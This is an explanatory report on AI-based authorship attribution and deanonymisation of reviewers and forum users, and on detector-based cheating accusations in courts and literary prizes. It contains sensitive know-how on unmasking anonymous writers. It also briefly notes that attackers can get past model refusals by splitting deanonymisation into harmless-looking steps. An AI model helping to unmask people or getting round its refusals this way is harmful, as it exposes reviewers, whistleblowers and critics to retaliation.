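Opus 5.5 did about as well on op-eds in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese. A model's exact version is much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified it correctly for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from 2026 models. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead.

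The explanations link hedged claims to GPT, dry wit and quiet endings to Claude, and piled-up adjectives and invented sources to Gemini. They also cite punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes, which a copy editor could easily change.

The 99.8% figure is how often Fable 5.2 recognises a text from one of the three big laboratories. Someone with a text of unknown origin needs to know how often the answer "Anthropic" is right. In this test it was right only 51% of the time, and "OpenAI" was right 39% of the time. Both figures are low partly because the eight smaller laboratories produced about 60% of the texts, and Fable 5.2 attributed roughly 18% of those to Anthropic. If Claude had written 300 of 1,000 AI texts and the smaller laboratories 100, only about 18 texts would be wrongly attributed to Anthropic, and about 94% of the "Anthropic" answers would be right.

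### Models that write like other models

Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. Fable 5.2 correctly traced 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It traced none of the texts by their successor, Kimi K3, to Moonshot and attributed nearly all of them to Claude. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, could explain this because the new model may pick up the old one's style. Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory in which US agencies reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The detectors also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

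Detectors might also name Claude because they guess a famous laboratory when they don't recognise a new model, or because recent models have all drifted towards the same dense style. Desai and colleagues tested this with Delta, the measure based on common words, which doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT on Delta, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude (rank correlation 0.85). Adjusting for six measures of dense writing roughly halved Kimi K3's shift towards Claude, but its nearest neighbour was still a Claude model.

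The resemblance is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. A model trained on web text that includes a lot of Claude's prose might sound like Claude even if nobody deliberately copied it. An accusation of distillation needs other evidence, such as a laboratory's records of who queried its model.

### Which person wrote it

For human writers, Desai and colleagues used only texts that had never been public or that appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper and a program co-chair of that conference, ran this part himself with approval from his university's ethics board, and his co-authors never saw the reviews. The models received only the text of each review and had no web access.

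| Texts | Number | Right name, Fable 5.2 | Right name, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Private reviews from six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Signed reviews in open-review journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
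| New Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Pangram labelled about half of the signed journal reviews as AI-written. Without those, Fable 5.2's accuracy on the signed reviews was 39%.

Stylometry tries to exclude the subject of a text, but these models use it to identify who wrote the text. On 34 papers that Pangram labelled human, Opus 5.5 named a co-author 12% of the time from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. But the subject doesn't explain all of the correct identifications. Opus 5.5 named 28% of the reviewers when it saw the review itself, compared with 2% when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review.

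The best predictor of whether a model could name a text's author was how much of that person's writing was probably in its training data. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the right username for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in that forum over an earlier twelve-month period. The share was 13% for users with 1 to 50, and 2% for users with none.

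More computation helps a model identify writers who are only slightly familiar to it. When Fable 5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting instead of its lowest, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, and from zero to about 8% on unfamiliar ones. The range of writers that models can identify will probably keep growing.

A model has no basis for naming Anna, because only her teachers have read her essays. This also makes the method useless to her teacher, because the model would fail to name her whether she, her brother or a chatbot wrote the essay. If the model named somebody else, that would be almost no evidence against her.

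A critic with twenty years of reviews online is much easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. Critics may be somewhat harder to recognise than novelists, but anyone could now spend a minute asking a model who wrote an unsigned attack.

### How far to trust a confident answer

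Desai and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for a quarter of its answers. Its reported confidence was usually lower than its accuracy. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more.

Even a small error rate can mean that many people are wrongly named. Fable 5.2 answered about 3,100 of these texts, and in roughly 100 of them it gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence. If someone ran it on a million similar texts, it would give a wrong name with at least 80% confidence about 3,000 times.

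The 87% figure also depends on who wrote the texts. If none of the writers in a collection had ever published anything, nearly every confident name would be wrong. The figure applies only to Fable 5.2. At the same threshold, Gemini 4 Argon was right 53% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7%.

Asking a model the same question several times is an easy but imperfect way to check its answer. Over five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. When its answer changed, it usually changed from one wrong name to another. Agreement across five runs could therefore justify further inquiry but not an accusation.

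### Imitating a writer the model already knows

Earlier tests of imitation gave the model samples of the target's writing. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment.

Opus 5.5 was familiar with the user and had identified their real comments for 166 accounts. In 74 of these (45%), it mistook at least one of its own imitations for the real user's writing. It never made this mistake for the 149 accounts where it neither knew the user nor had identified their comments.

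This doesn't show that the forgeries would fool a friend of the user or pass a proper comparison with the user's known writings. Opus 5.5 may have recognised only the few habits it had just put in. But if a model names a well-known critic as the author of an unsigned text, the critic can fairly answer that a chatbot could have written it in the critic's style, because the people whom models identify most reliably are also the easiest for models to imitate.

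### Adding a web search

In those tests the models used only what they had learned in training. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also let AI agents search the web. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links, summarised each person's posts and had an agent try to identify the person. The agents identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so truly anonymous users would be harder to identify.

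The agents also tried to identify scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details redacted. They apparently identified nine of the 33 who had talked about their past research, although nobody could fully verify the matches. Removing names from an interview is no longer enough to keep the speaker anonymous.

Lermen and colleagues then tried to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised every account, a search found the 100 most similar to a given profile, and stronger models chose one or gave no answer. With the threshold for answering set so that 99% of answers were right, the method found 45% of the matching accounts. An older technique that compares attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%. The size of the pool mattered surprisingly little. With 90% of answers right, the method found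 68% of the matches in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the pool of 89,000.

In real use, the person may have no account in the pool at all. The share of answers that are right is then:

precision = π × r / [π × r + π × m + (1 − π) × f]

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. Of those searches, r is the share that end in the right answer and m is the share that end in a wrong one. Of the searches with no true match, f is the share that produce any answer. Using Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 has a match, the method finds at least 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers right.

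That estimate looks fragile. In a million searches, 100 would have a match and the method would find 9 of them. For 90% of its answers to be right, it could make only one mistake in all the other searches. But the test included only 5,000 searches without a match, and no errors in 5,000 is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.06%, or about 600 wrong answers in a million searches, which would make only about 1.5% of the answers right. The method works when a match is likely, but nobody has shown that it works when matches are this rare.

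### Reviewers, sources and critics

Peer reviewers are probably the most exposed, because many of them publish a lot. Someone whose paper was rejected has the review, often a public list of reviewers, and perhaps a suspicion. Withholding the list may not be enough to protect reviewers, since Fable 5.2 named more than half of the ICML reviewers without one. The rejected author could also retaliate against someone who never saw the paper, because a wrong name may look as plausible as the right one.

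A whistleblower who has never published has much less to fear from what a model learned in training. The greater danger is an employer with years of staff emails, which provide both a list of suspects and writing samples to compare with a leaked memo. A journalist who summarises the memo instead of quoting it gives the employer less text to compare.

Pseudonymous critics are in between. Identifying a username doesn't identify a person, but a search like the one by Lermen and colleagues may then link the two. A new account offers some protection, though the Reddit test doesn't measure how much. It counted only the account's own username as correct, so it would have missed any case where a model traced a comment from a new account to the same person's old one.

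Paraphrasing hides some writers much better than others. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers, where the ideas reveal more about who wrote them. With 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it identified 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 after. They didn't test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, but it would presumably identify more writers. A reviewer who uses a chatbot as a disguise also risks being flagged for AI use, since Pangram flags most essays that a model has rewritten. Leaving out references to one's own papers is easy and may help more.

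Deleting old posts may hinder a web search, but it doesn't remove them from models that have already trained on them.

Refusals depend on how the user reaches the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the developer API. Many refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Desai and colleagues didn't report results for ordinary chat apps. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing. Companies could make their models refuse more consistently, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking such requests, because an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking steps, such as summarising posts and ranking profiles by similarity.

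## Accusations in schools and universities

Schools and universities have to decide whether one student, who often denies it, broke a rule, rather than pick an author out of thousands. The student can lose a grade, a visa or a degree as a result. Judges have now reviewed enough of these decisions to show which kinds they uphold.

### How a flag becomes a charge

Most cases begin with a teacher, who either sees that a detector has flagged an essay or notices something odd and then runs a detector. The teacher usually talks to the student before reporting the matter to an integrity office, where an official or panel decides whether the student broke the rules. Students can normally appeal within the institution and then go to court.

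Many institutions decide cases on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the charge must be more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. If a third of a detector's flags are wrong, as can happen where few students cheat, each flag still meets the standard. A school that punished every flagged student would then punish about one innocent student for every two guilty ones.

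Judges generally ask whether the institution acted reasonably and followed its own procedures, and rarely decide who wrote the essay. In the United States, public schools and universities must also give students due process, which at a minimum means notice of the charge and a fair chance to answer it. A court can therefore uphold a mistaken finding or overturn a correct one.

### Newby v. Adelphi

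Orion Newby, who has a diagnosis of autism, started at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. He joined Bridges, its support programme for students with autism and related conditions. That November he handed in an essay on Christianity and Islam that he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

Oelze and Newby met on 20 November and gave different accounts of the meeting. According to Marber (2026) in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Oelze reported that Newby denied having AI write the essay but said he had used Grammarly. Newby told Newsday and the court that he had instead mentioned grammar help from a tutor. Grammarly can correct a comma or write a whole paragraph, so even if both had agreed that he said he used it, that would have done little to show whether AI wrote the essay.

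Oelze filed a report the same day. Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism and AI writing, had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and Oelze thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby replied with results from two other detectors his parents had run, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote the essay.

On 3 December Michael LaCombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to reach its own decision, and advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, objecting that he had not been given an impartial hearing or an adviser. LaCombe refused the appeal on 7 December, 17 days after the original report, and said that a group of faculty had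 found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Marber annulled both the finding and the refusal of the appeal as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She gave four grounds:

- Oelze's email undermined the charge on which both decisions rested.
- Adelphi's rules entitle an accused student to an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one.
- LaCombe did not consider the two detector results in Newby's favour.
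- LaCombe decided the appeal against his own decision, which left the right of appeal without any substance.

Marber ordered Adelphi to expunge the record and cancel the sanction. Newby, who no longer has a violation on his record, says the ruling cleared his name. Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is accurate, and she did not hold that detectors in general are unreliable or that universities may never use them. Because she sits on a trial court, other judges don't have to follow her decision.

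The email seems the weakest of the four grounds. It can be read as withdrawing the charge, but at least as easily as advice on wording an appeal. The ignored detector results matter more, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one student in ten uses AI, and that Turnitin flags 90% of AI essays but also 10% of honest essays by students like Newby. A flagged essay then has a 50% chance of being AI-written. If each of the other two detectors clears 90% of honest essays and half of AI essays, and their errors are independent, two clear results lower that chance to 24%. If Turnitin wrongly flags only 1% of the honest essays, they lower it only from 91% to 76%. LaCombe might have had good reason to give the two results little weight, but he needed to look at them first.

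In *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore draws the narrow lesson that someone who had no part in the first decision should hear the appeal.

### Findings that survived

Five days after the Newby ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a much heavier penalty, the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota. Yang took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024. He took it remotely while travelling in Morocco, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. The rules allowed class materials but no AI tools.

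The graders thought Yang's answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they put the exam questions to ChatGPT and found that its answers contained near-identical examples and, in several places, identical wording. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page reply. The university offered him a choice between accepting expulsion and a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing.

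A panel of five faculty members and students heard the case in November 2024. Yang had an advocate, and both sides called and questioned witnesses. The record included an AI-probability score, but *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel did not rely on detector evidence. The panel accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and it pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. It voted five to zero against him, according to *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025), and a vice provost later rejected his appeal.

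Yang then sued in several courts. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed his civil rights suit, finding that he had received detailed notice, an advocate and an appeal. In February 2026 the state appeals court found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion. Some of his other suits were still open that month.

The panel's trust in the graders is the least convincing part of the case. The experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer suggests that this trust was justified only if the graders often used chatbots for writing themselves. The overlap with ChatGPT's answers is better evidence, but its strength depends on how often honest candidates' answers to the same questions also overlap with ChatGPT's, since textbook definitions and stock examples will turn up in both. Running the same comparison on the other candidates' papers would show how often that happens. At the hearing, Yang's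 advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the evidence, and the chair stopped him because the panel "does not create new evidence". That rule is sensible for a hearing, but it means someone has to run the comparison beforehand.

In 2023, two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted the script of a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for a history project. Their teacher, Susan Petrie, had told the class that they could use AI to brainstorm topics but not to write the script. Turnitin flagged parts of the script. According to Levenson's (2024) *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Petrie then opened the document's revision history. It showed large pasted passages and about 52 minutes of work by one of the students, whom the court calls RNH, while other students had spent seven to nine hours.

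Some of the sources didn't exist. The first footnote cited a book called *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball*, and the third cited an author named Jane Doe. Petrie showed RNH the results, and the next day RNH admitted to the head of social studies that he had pasted in text from Grammarly. He received a zero on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, and had to start again alone. His grade for the year was a C-plus instead of a B-minus.

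His parents sued, arguing that the school had never made its AI rules clear. The student handbook didn't mention AI, though it did forbid "unauthorized use of technology". But RNH had attended a school lesson on AI, and Levenson found it likely that RNH later told an official that students who use AI must say so. In November 2024, Levenson refused to order the school to change the grade and the record. The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

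The most recent of these rulings comes from Dubai, where in December 2023 a university accused a master's student in law of submitting a thesis that wasn't his own work. An investigator concluded that he had used AI for parts of it and had copied other passages without acknowledgement, and the university dismissed him. The student argued that AI detectors are unreliable. On 29 October 2026 Dubai's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ruled that doubts about detectors did not cancel the other evidence, Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. The appeal court's expert had checked the references and found that the thesis cited judicial rulings that did not exist.

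### What separates the cases

| Case | Main evidence besides a detector | Who reviewed the teacher's or official's accusation | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby | The professor's sense of the student's voice | One official, who also decided the appeal | Finding annulled |
| Yang | Overlap with ChatGPT's answers, irrelevant sources, inconsistent testimony | A five-member panel, then a vice provost | Expulsion upheld |
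| Hingham | Pasted text, invented books, an admission | The head of department | Injunction refused |
| Dubai | Invented rulings and references | A faculty committee, then an internal appeal | Dismissal upheld |

Without the detector scores, the cases in the last three rows would still stand, but little would remain of the case against Newby. Adelphi also had the worst procedure, so the table can't show whether its weak evidence or its poor procedure mattered more. Three of Marber's four grounds concern procedure. Since American judges generally defer to universities on academic matters, Adelphi might well have won on the same thin evidence if it had given Newby an adviser and a second decision-maker. The Yang case supports this, because much of the evidence there was also teachers' judgment, and the full hearing did a lot to protect the result.

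Invented references are especially useful evidence because anyone can check them in a library catalogue, without analysing style. A law student who cites a ruling that doesn't exist has also broken the rules of scholarship, whether he or a chatbot invented it, so the university doesn't have to prove who wrote the sentence. However, all three institutions that won were dealing with work from 2023 or 2024. Chatbots that search the web probably invent fewer sources than the chatbots of those years did, so this kind of evidence is likely to become rarer.

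In November 2026 Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI help in some of his academic writing and an opinion article, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns* (2026). He had asked Claude whether his text showed signs of AI use. In Legouge's account, *Il avait demandé à Claude si son texte trahissait l'IA* (2026), his chats and publications revealed far more than a detector's score.

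Findings about a student's honesty during the inquiry need more caution. Contradictions can be a sign of lying, but frightened people also contradict themselves when they are trying to remember how they wrote something months ago. Yang's panel counted his inconsistent testimony and repeated excuses against him, and Yale suspended a student mainly for how he had behaved towards its committee.

### Two suits still pending

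The Yale student is Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur in the executive MBA programme. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* summarises his complaint, which alleges that Yale flagged his spring 2024 final exam with the detector GPTZero and that officials pressed him to confess. According to the Yale Daily News, the school's Honor Committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", and later found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him a failing grade.

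Rignol sued in February 2025 on claims including breach of contract and national-origin discrimination, which Yale has asked the judge to dismiss. In May 2025 the judge refused to reinstate him while the case went on because doing so would neither exonerate him nor repair his reputation, according to Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025) records that in November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request. No ruling so far has assessed the GPTZero flag.

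The Michigan case is more directly about writing style. The University of Michigan put a student on disciplinary probation for using AI in course papers and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and she argues that the university mistook writing traits linked to her disabilities for AI. She sued in February 2026 under disability law and for lack of due process. Reason reports that on 28 July a federal judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym but did not consider whether she had used AI.

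If the case goes to trial, her lawyers will need evidence that detectors or teachers flag people with her conditions more often than other people. Such evidence is scarce, and the studies of autistic writers and of students with disabilities did not look separately at obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### What institutions do with detectors

Curtin University in Australia switched off Turnitin's AI detection in January 2026, and Newsday reports that a growing number of American colleges have banned AI detectors. The strongest argument for a ban is the Newby case, where the detector's score of 100% seems to have made further investigation look unnecessary.

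Even if a school bans detectors, a suspicious teacher can paste an essay into a free website or a chatbot in less than a minute, and the student may never learn of it. An official detector at least has a known version and threshold, and an accused student can ask for its error rate. Yang complained that Minnesota staff had submitted his exam answers to ChatGPT and to a detector, but McKenzie found that he had cited no law against using AI software to investigate cheating. The answers in the record also contained nothing that identified him. A school that bans detectors therefore needs to say whether the ban covers chatbots.

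Other institutions keep detectors as one piece of evidence among several. Turnitin itself recommends this, describing its product as "one, but not the only, tool". In practice, this can mean different things. At Hingham, the flag led a teacher to check the revision history, which would have supported the charge even without the flag. Adelphi said it had weighed other factors too, including the essay's content and Oelze's ten years of experience. But a teacher who has already seen a score of 100% will find it hard to judge an essay's voice independently. Tim Grant's rule for forensic analysts applies here too, so a teacher should write down what seems wrong with the essay before looking at the score.

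Hingham had also prepared for disputes by giving students written guidance. It told them to do all take-home writing in an assigned Google document, so that software could record the drafting, and not to paste in blocks of text from elsewhere. This made a sudden paste suspicious, whereas at a school without these rules it might only mean that a student preferred a different word processor. Students who used AI also had to attach the whole exchange and explain why they had used it.

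There are few good figures on how common these accusations are. In a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, published in January 2026, 73% of professors said they had dealt with integrity issues over students' use of AI. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, found that nearly nine in ten students had used AI in academic work. Much of that use breaks no rule, and neither figure measures how many teachers rely on a detector.

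### What an accusation costs

The evidence of harm to accused students consists mostly of individual stories, but the harm they describe is serious. Newby, then in his first semester, told Newsday that he thought he was going to be arrested. His family spent a six-figure sum to overturn an order to attend a workshop, because a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Adelphi called the workshop nondisciplinary, but a sanction that counts towards the next one is not minor, and a light first penalty doesn't justify a university's use of weak evidence.

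For a foreign student, the consequences can extend beyond the university. When Minnesota expelled Yang, he lost his student status and therefore his legal right to stay in the United States. Rignol had paid $208,500 in tuition, according to the Yemeni news site Almontasaf, which in July 2026 described his case as a federal suit with 13 counts.

Going to court can also make an accusation public. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that Rignol first sued as John Doe but lost the right to do so. The Michigan student, who wants to become a doctor, now faces the same problem. Some innocent students will accept a reflective essay or a workshop as a penalty rather than have search engines permanently link their names to cheating.

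Court cases are a poor guide to how many accusations are false, because they come from people with money, confidence or a great deal to lose. A student who quietly accepts a zero leaves no court record. Newby's lawyer says that many parents have contacted him with similar problems, which suggests that Newby isn't alone but doesn't show how common such cases are.

Accusations also damage trust, and the damage can outlast the case. The panel that expelled Yang concluded that he had destroyed the trust a doctoral student and his professors need, but if he was innocent, the university was responsible for that loss. Britt Paris, who chairs the AI committee of the American Association of University Professors, told Newsday that teachers "don't need to think about our students as adversaries".

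### What teachers are up against

Many teachers more often see the opposite failure, in which students cheat and nobody stops them. In July 2026 an economics professor at Brown said that the university would have done nothing about students who used AI on their midterm if he hadn't gone public, according to 960 WELI's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026). *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (LaChance, 2026) quotes him as "more disappointed by the reaction of the university" than by the cheating. This is one side's account, but many teachers would recognise the position it describes, in which they have to report cheating and carry most of the burden of proving it.

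Following up flags mainly takes staff time. With a false positive rate of 1%, a school that receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, would have about 188 flags. If checking the drafts and sources, meeting the student and writing a report takes two hours per flag, the school needs more than nine weeks of one person's full-time work. American adjuncts, part-time lecturers on short contracts, often earn about $2,000 per course. Paris says their workload has already risen as they redesign assignments and grade more carefully. These teachers will be tempted either to treat the score as proof or to ignore the flag.

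Cheating that is missed or ignored also does harm. The harm is spread over classmates who did the work and people who later rely on the qualification, and none of them can appeal. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure a particular person used AI. He also thought it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could get top grades that way and face no consequences.

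However, some of this work takes only a few minutes, such as looking up five footnotes or opening a version history. If Anna's teacher did both before mentioning AI to her, he might find that she cited a book that doesn't exist, or that she drafted steadily for two weeks, in which case he might not need to accuse her.

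## Accusations in publishing, prizes and peer review

A teacher who doubts a student's essay can ask the student about it privately, but a prizewinning story is public, so any reader can run it through a detector and post the score with the writer's name. Readers did this to the winners of two literary prizes in 2026, and the organisers had to investigate in public.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

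In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife. The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories on its website, as it had since 2012.

On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that ChatGPT had written Nazir's story. Another reader ran the story through Pangram, which labelled all of it AI-generated, according to Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026). Pangram also flagged all of the story by John Edward DeMicoli, from Malta, and 89% of the one by Sharon Aruparayil, from India. Aruparayil told the journalist Vauhini Vara that only humans had worked on her story, according to The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026).

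*Granta*'s staff had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude whether AI had generated Nazir's story. In her statement, Rausing (2026) quotes Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude added that a few passages, including one about an acre of farmland, were unlike a model's work. Rausing wrote that "perhaps we never will know", and that the AI criticism of these writers might reflect AI bias.

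The Foundation at first only asked the winners to confirm again that they hadn't used AI. An innocent writer and a guilty one would probably give the same answer, so their answers were almost no evidence. After more criticism, it reviewed all five stories. On 22 June, in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), its director-general cleared every regional winner, saying the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Staff had questioned the writers about their creative process, consulted the judges, and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes.

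The Foundation did not use detectors, partly because it did not want to upload unpublished work without the writers' consent. That is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but it hardly applies to five stories that were already online. Farook's other reason, that a detector can't provide conclusive evidence on its own, is stronger.

On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner. *Granta* had already ended its partnership with the prize, judging by a 22 June statement in which Farook thanked the magazine for its years of support and said the Foundation respected its decision.

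### The signs that readers pointed to

Qureshi's evidence was the story's many "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and its use of "hums". Other readers mocked its similes, such as "like sunrise over a sink" for a girl's smile. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one every 120 words.

Each sign counts as evidence only if it is more common in AI fiction than in human fiction of the same kind. Without a count of the dashes in, say, the other shortlisted stories, we can't tell whether 28 is unusually many. The "not X but Y" pattern is probably a better sign. James O'Sullivan, quoted by Global Voices, considers negation that sets up a revelation one of the most reliable features of current models' attempts at literary prose. But models learned the device from people, and a writer who likes it may well like aphorisms and elaborate similes too,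 so the three signs are not independent evidence.

Some of the criticism was about the story's quality and the judges' decision. The novelist Marlon James was appalled that a story containing the sunrise simile had won an international competition. Readers also found posts by Nazir praising AI. The posts make it somewhat more likely that he would use a chatbot, but many people who like the technology still write their own fiction.

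An experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer showed that frequent chatbot users can be very good at recognising AI prose. Its readers judged non-fiction articles independently of one another. Many of the people posting about Nazir, however, had already seen the accusation and the Pangram score, so a hundred such posts may contain only a few independent judgments.

### The detector's score and Claude's answer

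Pangram flagged all of the story's roughly ten segments, which is strong evidence unless something in Nazir's style misled it every time.

Many people ridiculed *Granta* for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was "not naive, but just a few months early", because the best general models now match trained detectors. But earlier models were much less accurate, and Rausing didn't say which version of Claude she used or how she worded the question, so nobody can tell how far to trust its answer. The criticism therefore seems fair for May, though it would be less so today.

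Claude's answer also didn't specify what kind of help the writer might have had. "Not produced unaided" describes both a story that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request and a human draft that a chatbot polished. Many readers would judge the two quite differently.

### Fifteen years of earlier winners

Vara asked Jenna Russell, a doctoral student who also works as a research scientist at Pangram, to run the prize's winning stories since 2012 through Pangram's detector. Longreads (2026) reprints the results. The detector flagged the three stories from 2026, one from 2025, and none from earlier years.

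The older winners are a good control because they won the same prize in the same genre, their writers came from the same regions, and ChatGPT can't have written those from before late 2022. If Pangram mistook lyrical Commonwealth fiction for machine prose, it should have flagged some of them. With five winners a year, there are about 55 stories from 2012 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of these, so its false positive rate on such stories is unlikely to be above about 5%. If four false flags had fallen at random among 75 stories, the chance of all four being in the last two years would be about 1 in 5,800.

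So something probably changed, and AI use is the obvious explanation. But writers may also have picked up chatbot phrases, and Pangram's developers may have trained the detector on some of the older stories, which had been online for years.

The control says much less about any single story. Take an invented prize where one winner in ten uses AI, and two jurors who disagree about how far to trust a detector that catches 97% of AI texts:

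| | Cautious juror | Trusting juror |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed false positive rate | 5.3%, the most that 55 clean results allow | 0.03%, the most that the large English benchmarks allow |
| Chance of AI use after a flag | 67% | 99.7% |
| Chance after the writer also shows drafts that an honest writer is five times as likely to have | 29% | 98.6% |

Both jurors reason correctly from the same flag and drafts, but they disagree about whether the benchmark error rate holds for recent literary fiction by writers from Trinidad or Zimbabwe. No published test has settled that question.

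### Nazir's drafts

Nazir said in the film announcing the award that he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before moving on, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). He had told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long. Because dictated text arrives in blocks, his successive drafts are better evidence of how he wrote the story than a typing log would have been.

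Drafts are strong evidence if their dates fit the writer's account and the changes between them look like someone working out a story. The Foundation published neither the drafts nor a description of what they showed, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. It also had an interest in clearing its own winners. An independent examiner could have reported on the drafts without the intrusion of publishing them.

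### The Caine Prize and two withdrawn books

In October the Caine Prize for African Writing went to "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. Days later Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged nearly all of it. The only exception was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI.

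In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the magazine defended the article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. That was a sensible check, but 25 clean results rule out only false positive rates above about 11%.

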